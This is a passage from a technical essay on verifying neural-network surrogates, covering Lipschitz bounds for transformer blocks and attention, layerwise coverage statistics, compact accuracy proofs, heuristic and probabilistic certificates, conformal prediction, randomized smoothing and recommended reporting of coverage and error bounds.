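An editing experiment gives more direct evidence of stretching. Andric reduced the feed-forward output in block 15 of TinyLlama to 33 percent of normal to see whether the model would refuse more harmful requests. This changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the final hidden state by up to 42.23. If the final hidden state is the output of the last block, the largest change grew about tenfold over the six blocks after block 15. The constants of those six blocks must then multiply to at least 9.9, a geometric mean of about 1.47, so at least one of them is greater than 1.

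This edit is far larger than a rounding error, and the blocks may respond differently to small changes. But a constant of at most 1 would be surprising in any case. A transformer block adds an update to its input, so if the update didn't depend on the input, the constant would be exactly 1. For the constant to be below 1, the update has to counteract changes in the input.

### On and off the traced prompts

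For the ten traced prompts, the theorem adds nothing to what Andric measured. Running the whole stitched model on them took about 16 seconds and showed that the difference never exceeded 2.13 at any layer. A theorem that combined perfect block measurements could not give a limit below 2.13.

Neither premise has support for other prompts. A new prompt produces new vectors, and a block's error on them may be larger than any error in the trace. The vectors may also lie outside the ball where the feed-forward constant holds. Andric does not claim a formal guarantee for all inputs and presents the result as a plausible story that depends on the assumptions.

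The zero-failure bound would support a coverage claim about new prompts if the tester ran the stitched model on prompts drawn at random from a stated collection. The claim would not require any Lipschitz constants.

The theorem becomes useful when the block errors are themselves proved. A verifier that can't handle a 22-block model might handle single blocks, and the theorem would then combine the results. But a proof for a single block usually covers only a limited region of inputs, so we must also show that the block's outputs for that region fall inside the next block's region, with room for the accumulated error. The boxes that Ladner and Althoff built around reworded sentences in GPT-2 did not meet this condition.

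### Coverage does not add up the same way

Proved error bounds can be combined because each one holds for every input, so they all hold at once. A coverage figure describes only the fraction of inputs within tolerance, and those inputs can differ from layer to layer.

Suppose each of 22 layers has 95.5 percent of tokens within tolerance. The share of tokens within tolerance at every layer is 95.5 percent if the same tokens fail each time, but 1 percent if no token fails at more than one layer, because the failures then add up to 22 × 4.5 = 99 percent. If failures at different layers are independent, the share is 0.955²², or about 36 percent.

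| Coverage at each of 22 layers | Lowest share passing everywhere | Share if failures are independent | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.5 percent | 1 percent | 36 percent | 95.5 percent |
| 99 percent | 78 percent | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 97.8 percent | 97.8 percent | 99.9 percent |

Guaranteeing 95 percent for all 22 layers together takes a coverage of about 99.8 percent at each.

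A token can pass at every layer and still have a large error in the stitched model, because each surrogate there receives the output of the one before it and attention can carry over an error from an earlier token. The composition theorem applies to a prompt only if every token passes at every layer. With 25 tokens, 22 layers and independent failures of 4.5 percent, that would happen about once in 100 billion prompts.

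### Whether attention has a Lipschitz constant

Besides relying on loose numbers, the second premise can fail entirely. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the standard form of attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

Their argument works even when each token is a single number. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying them, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the tokens. Take three tokens with the values 0, c and −c. The first token's scores are all zero, so it gives equal weight to all three and its output is their average, 0. If its value rises slightly above 0, its weight shifts from −c toward c. The output then changes at a rate of

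(1 + 2c²) / 3

times the change in the input. The rate is 67 when c is 10 and 6,667 when c is 100, and it has no upper limit.

The constant is finite when inputs are limited in size. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews several such results, in which the constant grows with the length of the text and the size of the inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction matters little in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. That guarantees a finite constant, but Kim and colleagues point out that knowing it exists does not tell us its size, which may be too large to be useful.

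Current transformers also normalize vectors before or after attention. Layer normalization subtracts a vector's mean and divides by

√(variance + s)

where s is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It then applies learned scale and shift values. As *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) shows, this limits the size of each token's vector however large the input was. Attention that receives only normalized vectors therefore has a finite constant.

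But the normalization layer has a constant too, and it is large. When all the numbers in a vector are nearly equal, the variance is close to zero and the layer divides by about √s, so no constant would exist if s were zero. With the common setting s = 10⁻⁵, the layer magnifies small differences about 316 times, before any learned scaling. For vectors of 768 numbers and learned scales of 1, Kim and colleagues' formula bounds the constant at about 243,000 in the L∞ norm. They call this bound loose, but the true constant in that norm is at least about 630, the value reached where all the numbers are equal.

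With normalization, an attention layer can have a constant that holds for every input. However, this constant reflects nearly uniform vectors that a trained model may never produce, and the theorem multiplies it through every layer. Attention constants computed from the weights, like Andric's, can hold for all inputs only if the calculation also includes the normalization.

### Training transformers to have small constants

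A developer can instead design a transformer to have a small constant. Kim and colleagues replaced the product in the attention score with the squared distance between tokens and made two of the weight matrices equal. This version has a constant however large the input values are, and in the L∞ norm the proved limit on that constant grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the text's length. It predicted the next character about as well as ordinary attention in tests. Dividing each attention layer by its proved limit made the models noticeably worse at the same depth, though adding layers made up most of the difference.

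Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the constant of the whole model throughout training. After every training step, they capped how much each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They also removed layer normalization, scaled down the attention scores, and changed how each block combines its update with its input. In an ordinary block, adding the update to the input can double a difference even if the update has a constant of 1, and 22 such doublings make a factor of about 4 million. In a model with N blocks, they instead used

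(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

which has a constant of at most 1 whenever the update does.

This worked well on a small scale. A model with two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, had a constant below 2 and correctly predicted 60 percent of the test characters or word pieces. Models with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text, showed a sharp trade-off between accuracy and the proved constant.

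| Model | Proved Lipschitz constant | Accuracy on the next token | Largest internal value seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no limit | none | 39.4 percent | 148,480 |
| Weight matrices capped at 1 | 10 | 21.2 percent | 14 |
| Weight matrices capped at 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 percent | 292 |
| Weight matrices capped at 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 percent | 160 |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the standard one. Its constant of 10²⁶⁴ is an upper limit, and the model's real sensitivity is probably far lower. Across 393,000 tokens, no internal value exceeded 160, which Newhouse and colleagues take as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. They note that there are tighter methods of calculating the constant, but they did not use them.

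A surrogate for the model with a constant of 10 would suit the composition theorem much better than one for TinyLlama, because errors could hardly grow from block to block. But that model predicts the next token correctly about half as often as the standard one.

Later work has narrowed this trade-off mainly by avoiding standard attention. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes new attention layers whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by construction. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports image classifiers with billions of parameters and proved robustness, which do not rely on attention because attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of Lipschitz-constrained networks, no transformer has yet been certified robust at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks, and limiting a transformer's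 constant is more useful for stabilizing training than for certification.

### A sampled maximum inside a certificate

A researcher may replace a proved constant with a measured one when the proved constant is too large to use. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* does this in its certificates for the deeper layers of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, yet states that all its certified results are sound. One kind of certificate covers claims such as "this attention head gives the most weight to the same token for every small change to the input".

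For a deeper layer, the method approximates everything before it with a linear function whose slope it calculates at the original input, then adds an allowance for the approximation error. The certificate is valid only if the allowance is at least as large as the biggest error anywhere in the region. The paper proves that this error is at most the radius of the region times the largest change in slope within it. The method has no practical way to calculate that largest change, so it takes the largest one found at 30 sampled points and adds an estimate for the variation between points. It then multiplies the result by a safety factor of 1.5 for BERT-tiny and 2 for GPT-2's next-word predictions.

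The largest change in slope among the 30 random points is, with 95 percent confidence, at least as large as the change at about 90 percent of points drawn the same way. The safety factor allows for larger changes at the remaining points, but nothing proves that it is large enough.

An allowance can be proved by multiplying Lipschitz constants. On a small four-layer transformer, the proved allowance ranged from 1.15 to 249, while the sampled allowance, including a safety factor of 1.5, ranged from 0.0046 to 0.22. The proved allowance was between 75 and 2,000 times larger. To be sound, an allowance must be at least as large as the true difference. The paper cites the existence of a proved limit that is always larger than the sampled value as evidence that soundness is preserved, but being below that limit doesn't establish this, since even a sampled allowance of zero would be below it.

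The empirical check is more informative. The team attacked its certificates for the models' final predictions with random samples and projected gradient descent, and found no counterexample in 450 cases (100 inputs to BERT-tiny and 50 to GPT-2, each at three radii). The attacks could have refuted only the 405 cases that the method had certified.

For GPT-2, the safety factor was originally 1.5, and the attack broke two certified cases. Raising the factor to 2 removed both failures but lowered the certified share at the largest radius from 54 to 40 percent. The lack of failures for GPT-2 is therefore partly a result of fitting the factor to the cases it was then tested on. The paper reports this.

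The BERT-tiny result is stronger, because the factor of 1.5 held in all 290 certified cases. But the three radii share the same 100 inputs, and a certificate at a large radius implies the ones at smaller radii, so the evidence amounts to at most 98 certified inputs. If those were a random sample, they would show with 95 percent confidence that at least 97 percent of such certificates survive this attack. The attack was modest, with 2,000 random samples and five 30-step searches per input in a space of 1,024 dimensions.

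Other results in the paper conflict with the claim that every certificate is sound. In the last layer of the small four-layer transformer, the method certified 34 of 40 attention claims at the smaller radius, but only 32 survived the attack. If both counts cover the same 40 claims, the attack refuted at least two certificates.

The discrepancy is larger for claims that certain tokens in GPT-2's first layer keep a minimum share of the attention. At the largest radius, the method certified 85.4 percent of 480 claims and 44.8 percent survived the attack, so at least 195 certificates would be false. The paper presents this as an advantage over the attack because the attack finds changes that disrupt the attention in cases the method had certified, but each such change is a counterexample to a certificate. The first-layer calculation doesn't use the sampled allowance, so a larger safety factor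 wouldn't fix this. Either the two columns count different things, or there is an error in the proof or the program.

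## Proved fractions and statistical certificates

The certificates for GPT-2's deeper layers relied on a sampled maximum, with no bound on the probability that this maximum was too small. Other methods also stop short of a proof for every input, but they make explicit what is left unproved. Some prove that a claim holds for a fraction of the inputs. Others use samples and bound the probability that the result is wrong. That probability can be over the sample the tester drew, the next input to arrive, noise that the method adds on purpose, or the random weights of the network.

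### Proving a network's accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The exact maximum function is the original and each network is a surrogate. An answer is either right or wrong, so a network's accuracy is its coverage at zero tolerance. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

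Each proof starts from a theorem that, for every network of this design, a certain calculation never returns more than the network's true accuracy. Running the calculation on one network's weights then proves a lower limit on that network's accuracy. The proof uses no sampling, so the limit has no confidence level. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

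The simplest proof runs the network on every input. To find shorter ones, Gross and colleagues studied how the networks work. The single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so most of the weight goes to the largest number, which the head copies to the output.

One proof has to check only combinations of three numbers, although each input has four. For the input 5, 9, 20, 12, the simpler versions keep 20 as the largest number and 12 as the last, and fill the other places with copies of one number from the original list, as in 5, 5, 20, 12 and 9, 9, 20, 12. If the network is right on all of these simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original. Shorter proofs consider two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest.

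| Proof | Average proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92 percent | 2⁴⁷ |
| Three numbers at a time | 95.3 percent | 2²⁵ |
| Two numbers at a time | 70.2 percent | 2²¹ |
| Two numbers at a time, without the correction described below | 34.9 percent | 2²¹ |
| Two numbers at a time, with simplified versions of two of the network's matrices | 28.3 percent | 2²¹ |

The listed 2⁴⁷ operations would mean about 8 million per input, which looks too high. Directly counting the operations in the matrix multiplications of a network this small gives fewer than 100,000 per input, which would put the total near 2⁴⁰. The proof with three numbers would still be about 30,000 times shorter.

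The proved accuracy falls because the short proofs treat related quantities as if they could vary separately. For example, the smallest value of y + (10 − y) for y between 0 and 10 is 10, but minimizing each term separately gives 0, because y is then 0 in one term and 10 in the other. The correction in the table moves the part of the second term that depends on y into the first. It raised the proved accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same amount of computation.

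Some losses can't be remedied this way. The matrix of attention scores follows one pattern almost exactly, with its strongest component about 620 times as large as the next. But this matrix is a product of smaller ones, and if a proof approximates each of them and assumes that their small errors combine in the worst way, the error limit is orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy bound becomes useless. The same thing happened when BlockCert's theorem multiplied the blocks' Lipschitz constants.

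The proved accuracy also assumes that every input is equally likely. The networks copy a number reliably only if it is above about 6. Under that assumption, only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so failures on these inputs hardly affect the average. If someone used a network only on such inputs, each would be 7,000 times as likely as the proof assumes. By the B-fold rule, a proved accuracy of 95.3 percent would then not rule out that the network is wrong every time.

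### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used a surrogate to prove a fraction of this kind in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

A researcher first turns an explanation of the network into an idealized network that works exactly as the explanation describes. For each pair, a checking program calculates how far the idealized network's score for the right answer leads the others, and an upper limit on how much the two networks' scores can differ. If the lead is too large for that difference to overturn, the program has proved that the real network is right on that pair. The share of pairs proved this way is a lower limit on the real network's accuracy.

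The checking program must be sound whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation can lower the proved accuracy but can't raise it above the true value. For 45 percent of the networks, the program proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent, and it ran three times faster than trying every pair. For the other 55 percent, the explanation may not fit the network, or it may fit but lead to a loose proof. Explanations from earlier research on the same task gave no useful bound.

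Writing such a proof by hand for each task is slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate one from a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the vectors at several layers from a single list of features. The proof propagates the error from layer to layer, as BlockCert's composition theorem does. The resulting bounds are informative for a single feed-forward layer but vacuous for the whole model.

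Part of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron, while the proof keeps only the strongest. The paper therefore penalizes this overlap when training crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of the input to a neuron from 30 to 60 percent, with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 percent of the full crosscoder's performance with the penalty and 10 percent without it. These measurements indicate that a tighter proof may be possible but don't supply one.

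### Estimating without a proof

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proofs won't scale to large networks, because a proof has to rule out every way small errors might combine. The center, which helped fund the work on compact proofs, proposes *heuristic explanations* instead. These assume that the parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved.

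One example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, whose output is the OR of two halves. If the halves were unrelated and each were true half the time, the output would be true for 75 percent of inputs. Accounting for a pattern in the NOT gates that makes the halves tend to disagree raises the estimate to 78.1 percent. Each AND gate in one half also corresponds to an OR gate in the other, so the halves are exact opposites and the output is always true. Both estimates were reasonable, but neither had an error bound.

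The center also made a heuristic estimate for one of the networks that find the largest of four numbers. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved limits were.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) aims to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so that its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about 3 million samples in all, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

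The center conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than its list of weights, that allows an estimator to match sampling. The conjecture does not require that the estimator can check the explanation. Wu and Jaburi's team followed the opposite rule, under which a false explanation could never produce a false guarantee. In the version for trained networks, the accuracy guarantee holds on average over the randomness of training.

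The first full results came in 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Their method estimates the network's mean output without running the network. It starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, along with higher-order statistics called *cumulants* that measure departures from a Gaussian. The mean calculated at the last layer is the estimate.

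For a network of fixed depth and width n, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their method needs time proportional to only n/ε², provided ε is small enough relative to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

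The method's advantage is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that its average output was the probability of exceeding a threshold. With about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take, their estimates had a relative error under 30 percent for probabilities of around two in a million. Sampling with that much computing is worse than guessing zero for probabilities this small. If none of the 5,695 samples exceeded the threshold, the zero-failure bound would only limit the probability to about 0.05 percent, but that limit holds with 95 percent confidence for any network.

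The error guarantee in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) is an average over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network. The method also doesn't account for how training changes the weights. According to the paper, specific higher-order statistics can become much more important in a trained network, and someone would have to specify which ones the algorithm should track. The method also compares better with sampling by number of arithmetic operations than by running time, and in practice it often takes longer.

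The center and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, opened the problem to outside teams in 2026. Contestants receive the weights of a random network and must estimate its average outputs within a fixed number of operations. The networks in the first phase were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers then made the networks wider and shallower, partly to give methods like the center's a better chance.

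### Sampling inside a verifier

Wang and Tsiotras's BaB-prob proves that an output is positive with at least a given probability. Instead of sampling, it splits the inputs as verifiers do, according to which ReLUs are active, then bounds the output on each piece and adds up the probabilities. If the output is always positive on pieces with 97 percent of the probability and never positive on pieces with 1 percent, the true fraction lies between 97 and 99 percent. More splitting narrows the range. The method requires a distribution with a formula, such as a Gaussian, and no such formula exists for the requests people send to a chatbot.

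*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) introduced ε-ProVe, which uses random samples to decide which boxes of inputs to accept as safe. The method draws random points from a box and records the range of the outputs. By Wilks's formula, this range probably contains the outputs for nearly all of the box. If the whole range is safe, the method accepts the box. If only part of it is safe, the method splits the box and tests the halves. With high confidence over the random draws, nearly all of the volume it accepts is safe, but an accepted box may still contain unsafe points.

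Accepting a box after 1,379 safe draws gives 99.9 percent confidence that at least 99.5 percent of its volume is safe. For 1,000 independent boxes, each accepted with 99.9 percent confidence, the guaranteed confidence in all of them together is only about 37 percent. The Bonferroni correction roughly doubles the number of draws to 2,757 per box and limits the chance of any mistake among the 1,000 boxes to at most 0.1 percent.

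PT-LiRPA, which Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli introduced in 2025, is a bound propagation method that estimates the limits on each layer's values from sampled inputs instead of proving them. The verifier may then treat an otherwise undecided ReLU as always active, and the final bound is much tighter. However, a rare input may produce a value outside the estimated limits, and the bound need not hold for it, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Extending the bound to every input requires an assumption about how far the most extreme values can lie beyond the sampled ones.

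In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw inputs at random and use a verifier to determine whether the classifier's answer stays the same throughout a small region around each one. The proofs cover only the sampled regions, so the guarantee for new inputs is statistical. With high probability over the sample, a new input from the same distribution is unlikely to have a nearby input that changes the answer.

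The sample size a statistical certificate needs doesn't depend on the number of input values. Each test either passes or fails, so by the binomial bound, 299 passes support 99 percent coverage whether the input has two values or 150,000. The number of values still affects how much computation each check takes, because the verifier has to handle the whole region around the input.

For language models, researchers have applied binomial intervals to prompt distributions specified in advance. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention and adds random text in front of them. The certificate bounds the probability, over the random text, that the model's answers to the set are unbiased. The result therefore applies to that set of prompts and that way of generating the text.

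Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, define distributions over whole conversations and bound the probability of a catastrophic reply. The lower bound reached 70 percent for the worst model. Such a bound is useful even if real users behave differently, because it proves, at the stated confidence, that the declared distribution contains many failures. An upper bound under the same distribution would be much weaker evidence of safety, since an attacker need not choose conversations from that distribution.

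### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses the errors measured on tested inputs to set a limit on the error for a new input. It assumes that the n tested inputs and the new input are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable.

Suppose we rank all n + 1 errors from smallest to largest, breaking ties at random. Because the inputs are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). In that case, at most k − 1 of the tested errors rank below it, and it can't exceed q, the k-th smallest tested error. Therefore

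P[e(x_new) ≤ q] ≥ k/(n + 1)

For a 95 percent guarantee, the tester picks the smallest whole number k that is at least 0.95(n + 1). With 19 tests, k is 19, and the limit is the largest error observed.

Wilks's formula requires 59 tests to support 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence. Conformal prediction requires only 19 because its probability is taken over both the sample and the new input. If a tester repeatedly drew 19 inputs and compared their largest error with the error on one new input, the limit would hold at least 95 percent of the time. But a tester who draws 19 inputs once and uses the same limit for a million new ones may get a limit that covers less than 95 percent of inputs. If the errors vary continuously, this happens in 38 percent of samples, and coverage falls below 90 percent in about 14 percent of samples.

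Nor does the guarantee hold separately for each kind of input. Suppose 5 percent of the people who use a speech recogniser have a strong regional accent, and the surrogate's error exceeds the limit for all of them. If it stays within the limit for everyone else, overall coverage is 95 percent, exactly as promised. In general, if a group makes up a share s of the inputs and overall coverage is 95 percent, coverage within the group can be as low as

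1 − 0.05/s

which is 75 percent for a fifth of the inputs and 50 percent for a tenth. At a share of 5 percent or less, the guarantee says nothing about the group.

The tester can calculate a separate limit for each group, which requires at least 19 tested inputs per group for a 95 percent guarantee. This doesn't work for single inputs, because the surrogate's error on a particular input is a fixed number, either within the limit or above it. The 95 percent describes the procedure, not that input. To know whether the error on a particular input is within the limit, the tester has to test that input or prove a bound on its error.

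Exchangeability also fails when the inputs in use differ from the tested ones, or when someone chooses the inputs in use. A token from a new prompt wouldn't be exchangeable with the tokens of BlockCert's ten stress prompts, even if Andric had drawn all the prompts at random. The prompts would be exchangeable, but ten prompts can support a guarantee of at most 10/11, or 91 percent.

### Filling the gaps between tested points

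A sample can support a claim about every input if the tester knows how fast the error can change between the tested points. Suppose the error has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and every input in the domain lies within a distance r of a tested one. If x′ is the tested input nearest to x, and M is the observed maximum error, then

e(x) ≤ e(x′) + L · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ M + L · r

If the original and the surrogate each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 5, their error has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. Testing 1,001 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1 puts every input in that range within 0.0005 of a tested point, so the error at any input can exceed the error at the nearest tested point by at most 0.005. If the largest observed error is 0.02, this proves that no input from 0 to 1 has an error above 0.025.

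With random points, the result also has a confidence level. Suppose we divide the same interval into 100 cells and draw 1,000 points. The chance that at least one cell receives no point is at most 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.4 percent. If every cell has a point, every input lies within 0.01 of a tested one, so the error is at most 0.02 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.12 for every input. The 0.4 percent refers only to the draw of the sample, not to a fraction of inputs.

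As with splitting, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values. The constant can also be far too large. For TinyLlama's first block, Andric's constant is 600,000, so the difference between the block and its copy could have a constant of 1.2 million. Adding at most 0.01 to the bound would then require a test within about 10⁻⁸ of every input.

The constant has to be proved, not estimated from the same tests. In the example of one fault among 65,536 inputs, a sample that misses the fault has zero error at every tested input. The estimated constant is then also zero, and the calculation gives a false error bound of zero for all inputs.

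### Randomized smoothing

If a network has no useful constant, smoothing can provide one. A *smoothed* version of any classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the answer that the original gives most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far an input can move before the smoothed answer can change.

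Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the probability that the original gives answer A on a noisy copy of x. If someone moves x by a distance d, the probability of A falls at most to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The worst case is a classifier that gives A on one side of a flat boundary and another answer on the other, with the boundary at right angles to the movement. The probability stays above one half, and A remains the most common answer, as long as d is less than

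R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Nobody can calculate p, the probability that a noisy copy of the input gets answer A, exactly for a large network, but sampling gives a lower confidence bound. If the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies all get answer A, then with 95 percent confidence p is at least 0.997, and the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within a distance of about 1.37. Cohen and colleagues, who first choose A using a separate set of noisy copies, certified 49 percent of ImageNet photographs as correctly classified under every change smaller than 0.5 in length.

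The certificate covers every input in a region. Its probability refers to the noise that the tester drew, not to how inputs are distributed, so an attacker who chooses an input in the region gains nothing unless the draw was unlucky. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. Each answer from the smoothed classifier takes many runs of the network. More noise gives larger regions but makes the images harder to recognize.

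### Correcting a program that is usually right

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990), in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, showed how to go from "right on most inputs" to "right on every input, with high probability". Their method works for functions with a suitable algebraic structure. The simplest case is a linear function on a finite set of numbers with wraparound arithmetic, which satisfies

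f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)

Suppose a program P computes f correctly on at least 99 percent of inputs, and we want f(x) for an input where P may be wrong. We pick r uniformly at random and calculate

P(x + r) − P(r)

If both calls to P are correct, this equals f(x). For any x, both r and x + r are uniformly random, so each call is wrong with probability at most 1 percent. Adding these probabilities gives an upper limit of 2 percent on the chance that the result is wrong, even though the calls aren't independent.

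Repeating the calculation with fresh values of r and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of error quickly. With 11 repetitions, the correct answer loses its majority only if at least six results are wrong, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 30 million.

Suppose the original in the 16-bit example is the linear function 3x, with results wrapping around at 65,536, and the surrogate is wrong on a single input. Calling the surrogate directly on that input always gives the wrong answer. The corrected version is wrong there only if r is zero or equals the faulty input, which has a probability of at most 2 in 65,536, or 0.003 percent. Knowing the faulty input no longer helps an attacker, because the attacker can't choose r.

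A tester can also check for linearity by picking random pairs x and y and testing whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that a program that passes for nearly all pairs agrees with some linear function on nearly all inputs. A separate check must then confirm that this is the intended function, because a program that computes 5x instead of 3x would pass the linearity test on every pair.

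The correction depends on an identity that holds exactly for every input. A language model's next-word predictions satisfy no known identity of this kind, so the correction can't turn high coverage on typical prompts into a reliable answer on an arbitrary one. Even the matrix multiplications inside a network, which are linear in exact arithmetic, satisfy the identity only approximately when a computer rounds the results.

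## Reporting coverage and bounds together

Few surrogates have a mathematical identity that would let users correct their rare failures. Users therefore need to know how often the error is small, how large it can get, and what evidence supports each figure.

### What to report

The table shows an example report for a hypothetical surrogate of a transformer block, which a researcher tests on 500 prompts. A prompt passes if the error is within 0.01 at every token.

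| Entry | Example | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Error measure and norm | Euclidean distance between the two output vectors | Taking 0.01 in the largest of 768 coordinates for 0.01 overall, when the Euclidean error could be 0.28 |
| Unit counted | Prompts | Taking 95 percent of tokens for 95 percent of prompts |
| Sampling distribution | Random draws from one month's log of user requests | Applying the figure to other kinds of text |
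| Independent units | 500 prompts, containing 12,400 tokens | Counting 12,400 tests |
| Coverage and its lower confidence bound, at several tolerances | At 0.01: 497 of 500 pass, so at least 98.4 percent with 95 percent confidence | Taking the fraction in the sample for the true coverage, or trusting a tolerance that someone chose to flatter the result |
| Observed maximum | 0.8 | Taking the largest error seen for a limit |
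| Search effort and worst error found | Projected gradient descent in a stated box of input vectors, 20 starts of 200 steps: 2.4 | Taking "no larger error known" as reassuring when nobody looked |
| Proved bound, with domain and premises | 15 for every vector in the same box, in real-number arithmetic | Extending the bound to inputs outside the box or to rounding errors |
| Uncovered inputs | All three failures are prompts that contain computer code | Assuming that failures are scattered at random |

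If nobody has searched for large errors or proved a bound, the entry should be "none" rather than blank, because a reader can't tell from a blank whether the researcher tried and failed or never tried. The coverage entry is most useful as a curve over tolerances, because different users accept errors of different sizes.

The number of independent units is easy to leave out when the result is perfect. Andric reports that the stitched TinyLlama predicted the same next word as the original on all of "a handful" of prompts about arithmetic and simple facts. If there were five prompts, drawn at random, we can be 95 percent confident that the two models agree on at least 55 percent of such prompts.

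### Official guidance

Government bodies have begun to ask for some of these entries in tests of AI models. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from an international network for AI measurement whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to report standard errors or intervals with their results and to match the statistic to the purpose, for example by using mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. A worst-case statistic from a finite set of tests should be labelled as an observed maximum.

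The same guidance tells evaluators to keep the data they use to adjust a test separate from the data they report. It calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out a model's abilities, and suggests keeping 20 to 30 percent of the items for the final evaluation as a starting point. For a surrogate, this means that inputs used to build or choose it can't count toward its coverage. Supporting 95 percent coverage takes 59 fresh prompts without a failure, so a researcher who sets aside 20 to 30 percent would need about 200 to 300 prompts in all.

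A reported fraction can describe *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed list of questions, or *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws this distinction. NIST's announcement of the publication, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because generalized accuracy estimates include extra uncertainty from the choice of questions.

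Coverage figures divide in the same way. BlockCert's are of the first kind and need no interval, because a rerun gives practically the same answer. NIST is also preparing broader advice. In January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, open for comment until the end of March, with a section on analyzing and reporting results.

### Which inputs an explanation fits

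The last entry in the table, what is known about the uncovered inputs, often takes the most work to fill in. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) give a method for it in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They start from a network explanation with middling interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps between inputs whose outcome the explanation predicts. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its mistakes don't count against the explanation.

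They then test pairs of inputs. Two inputs are compatible if swapping the relevant internal values in either direction gives the predicted result. They search for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98 percent of pairs are compatible, and put the remaining inputs in another bucket. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

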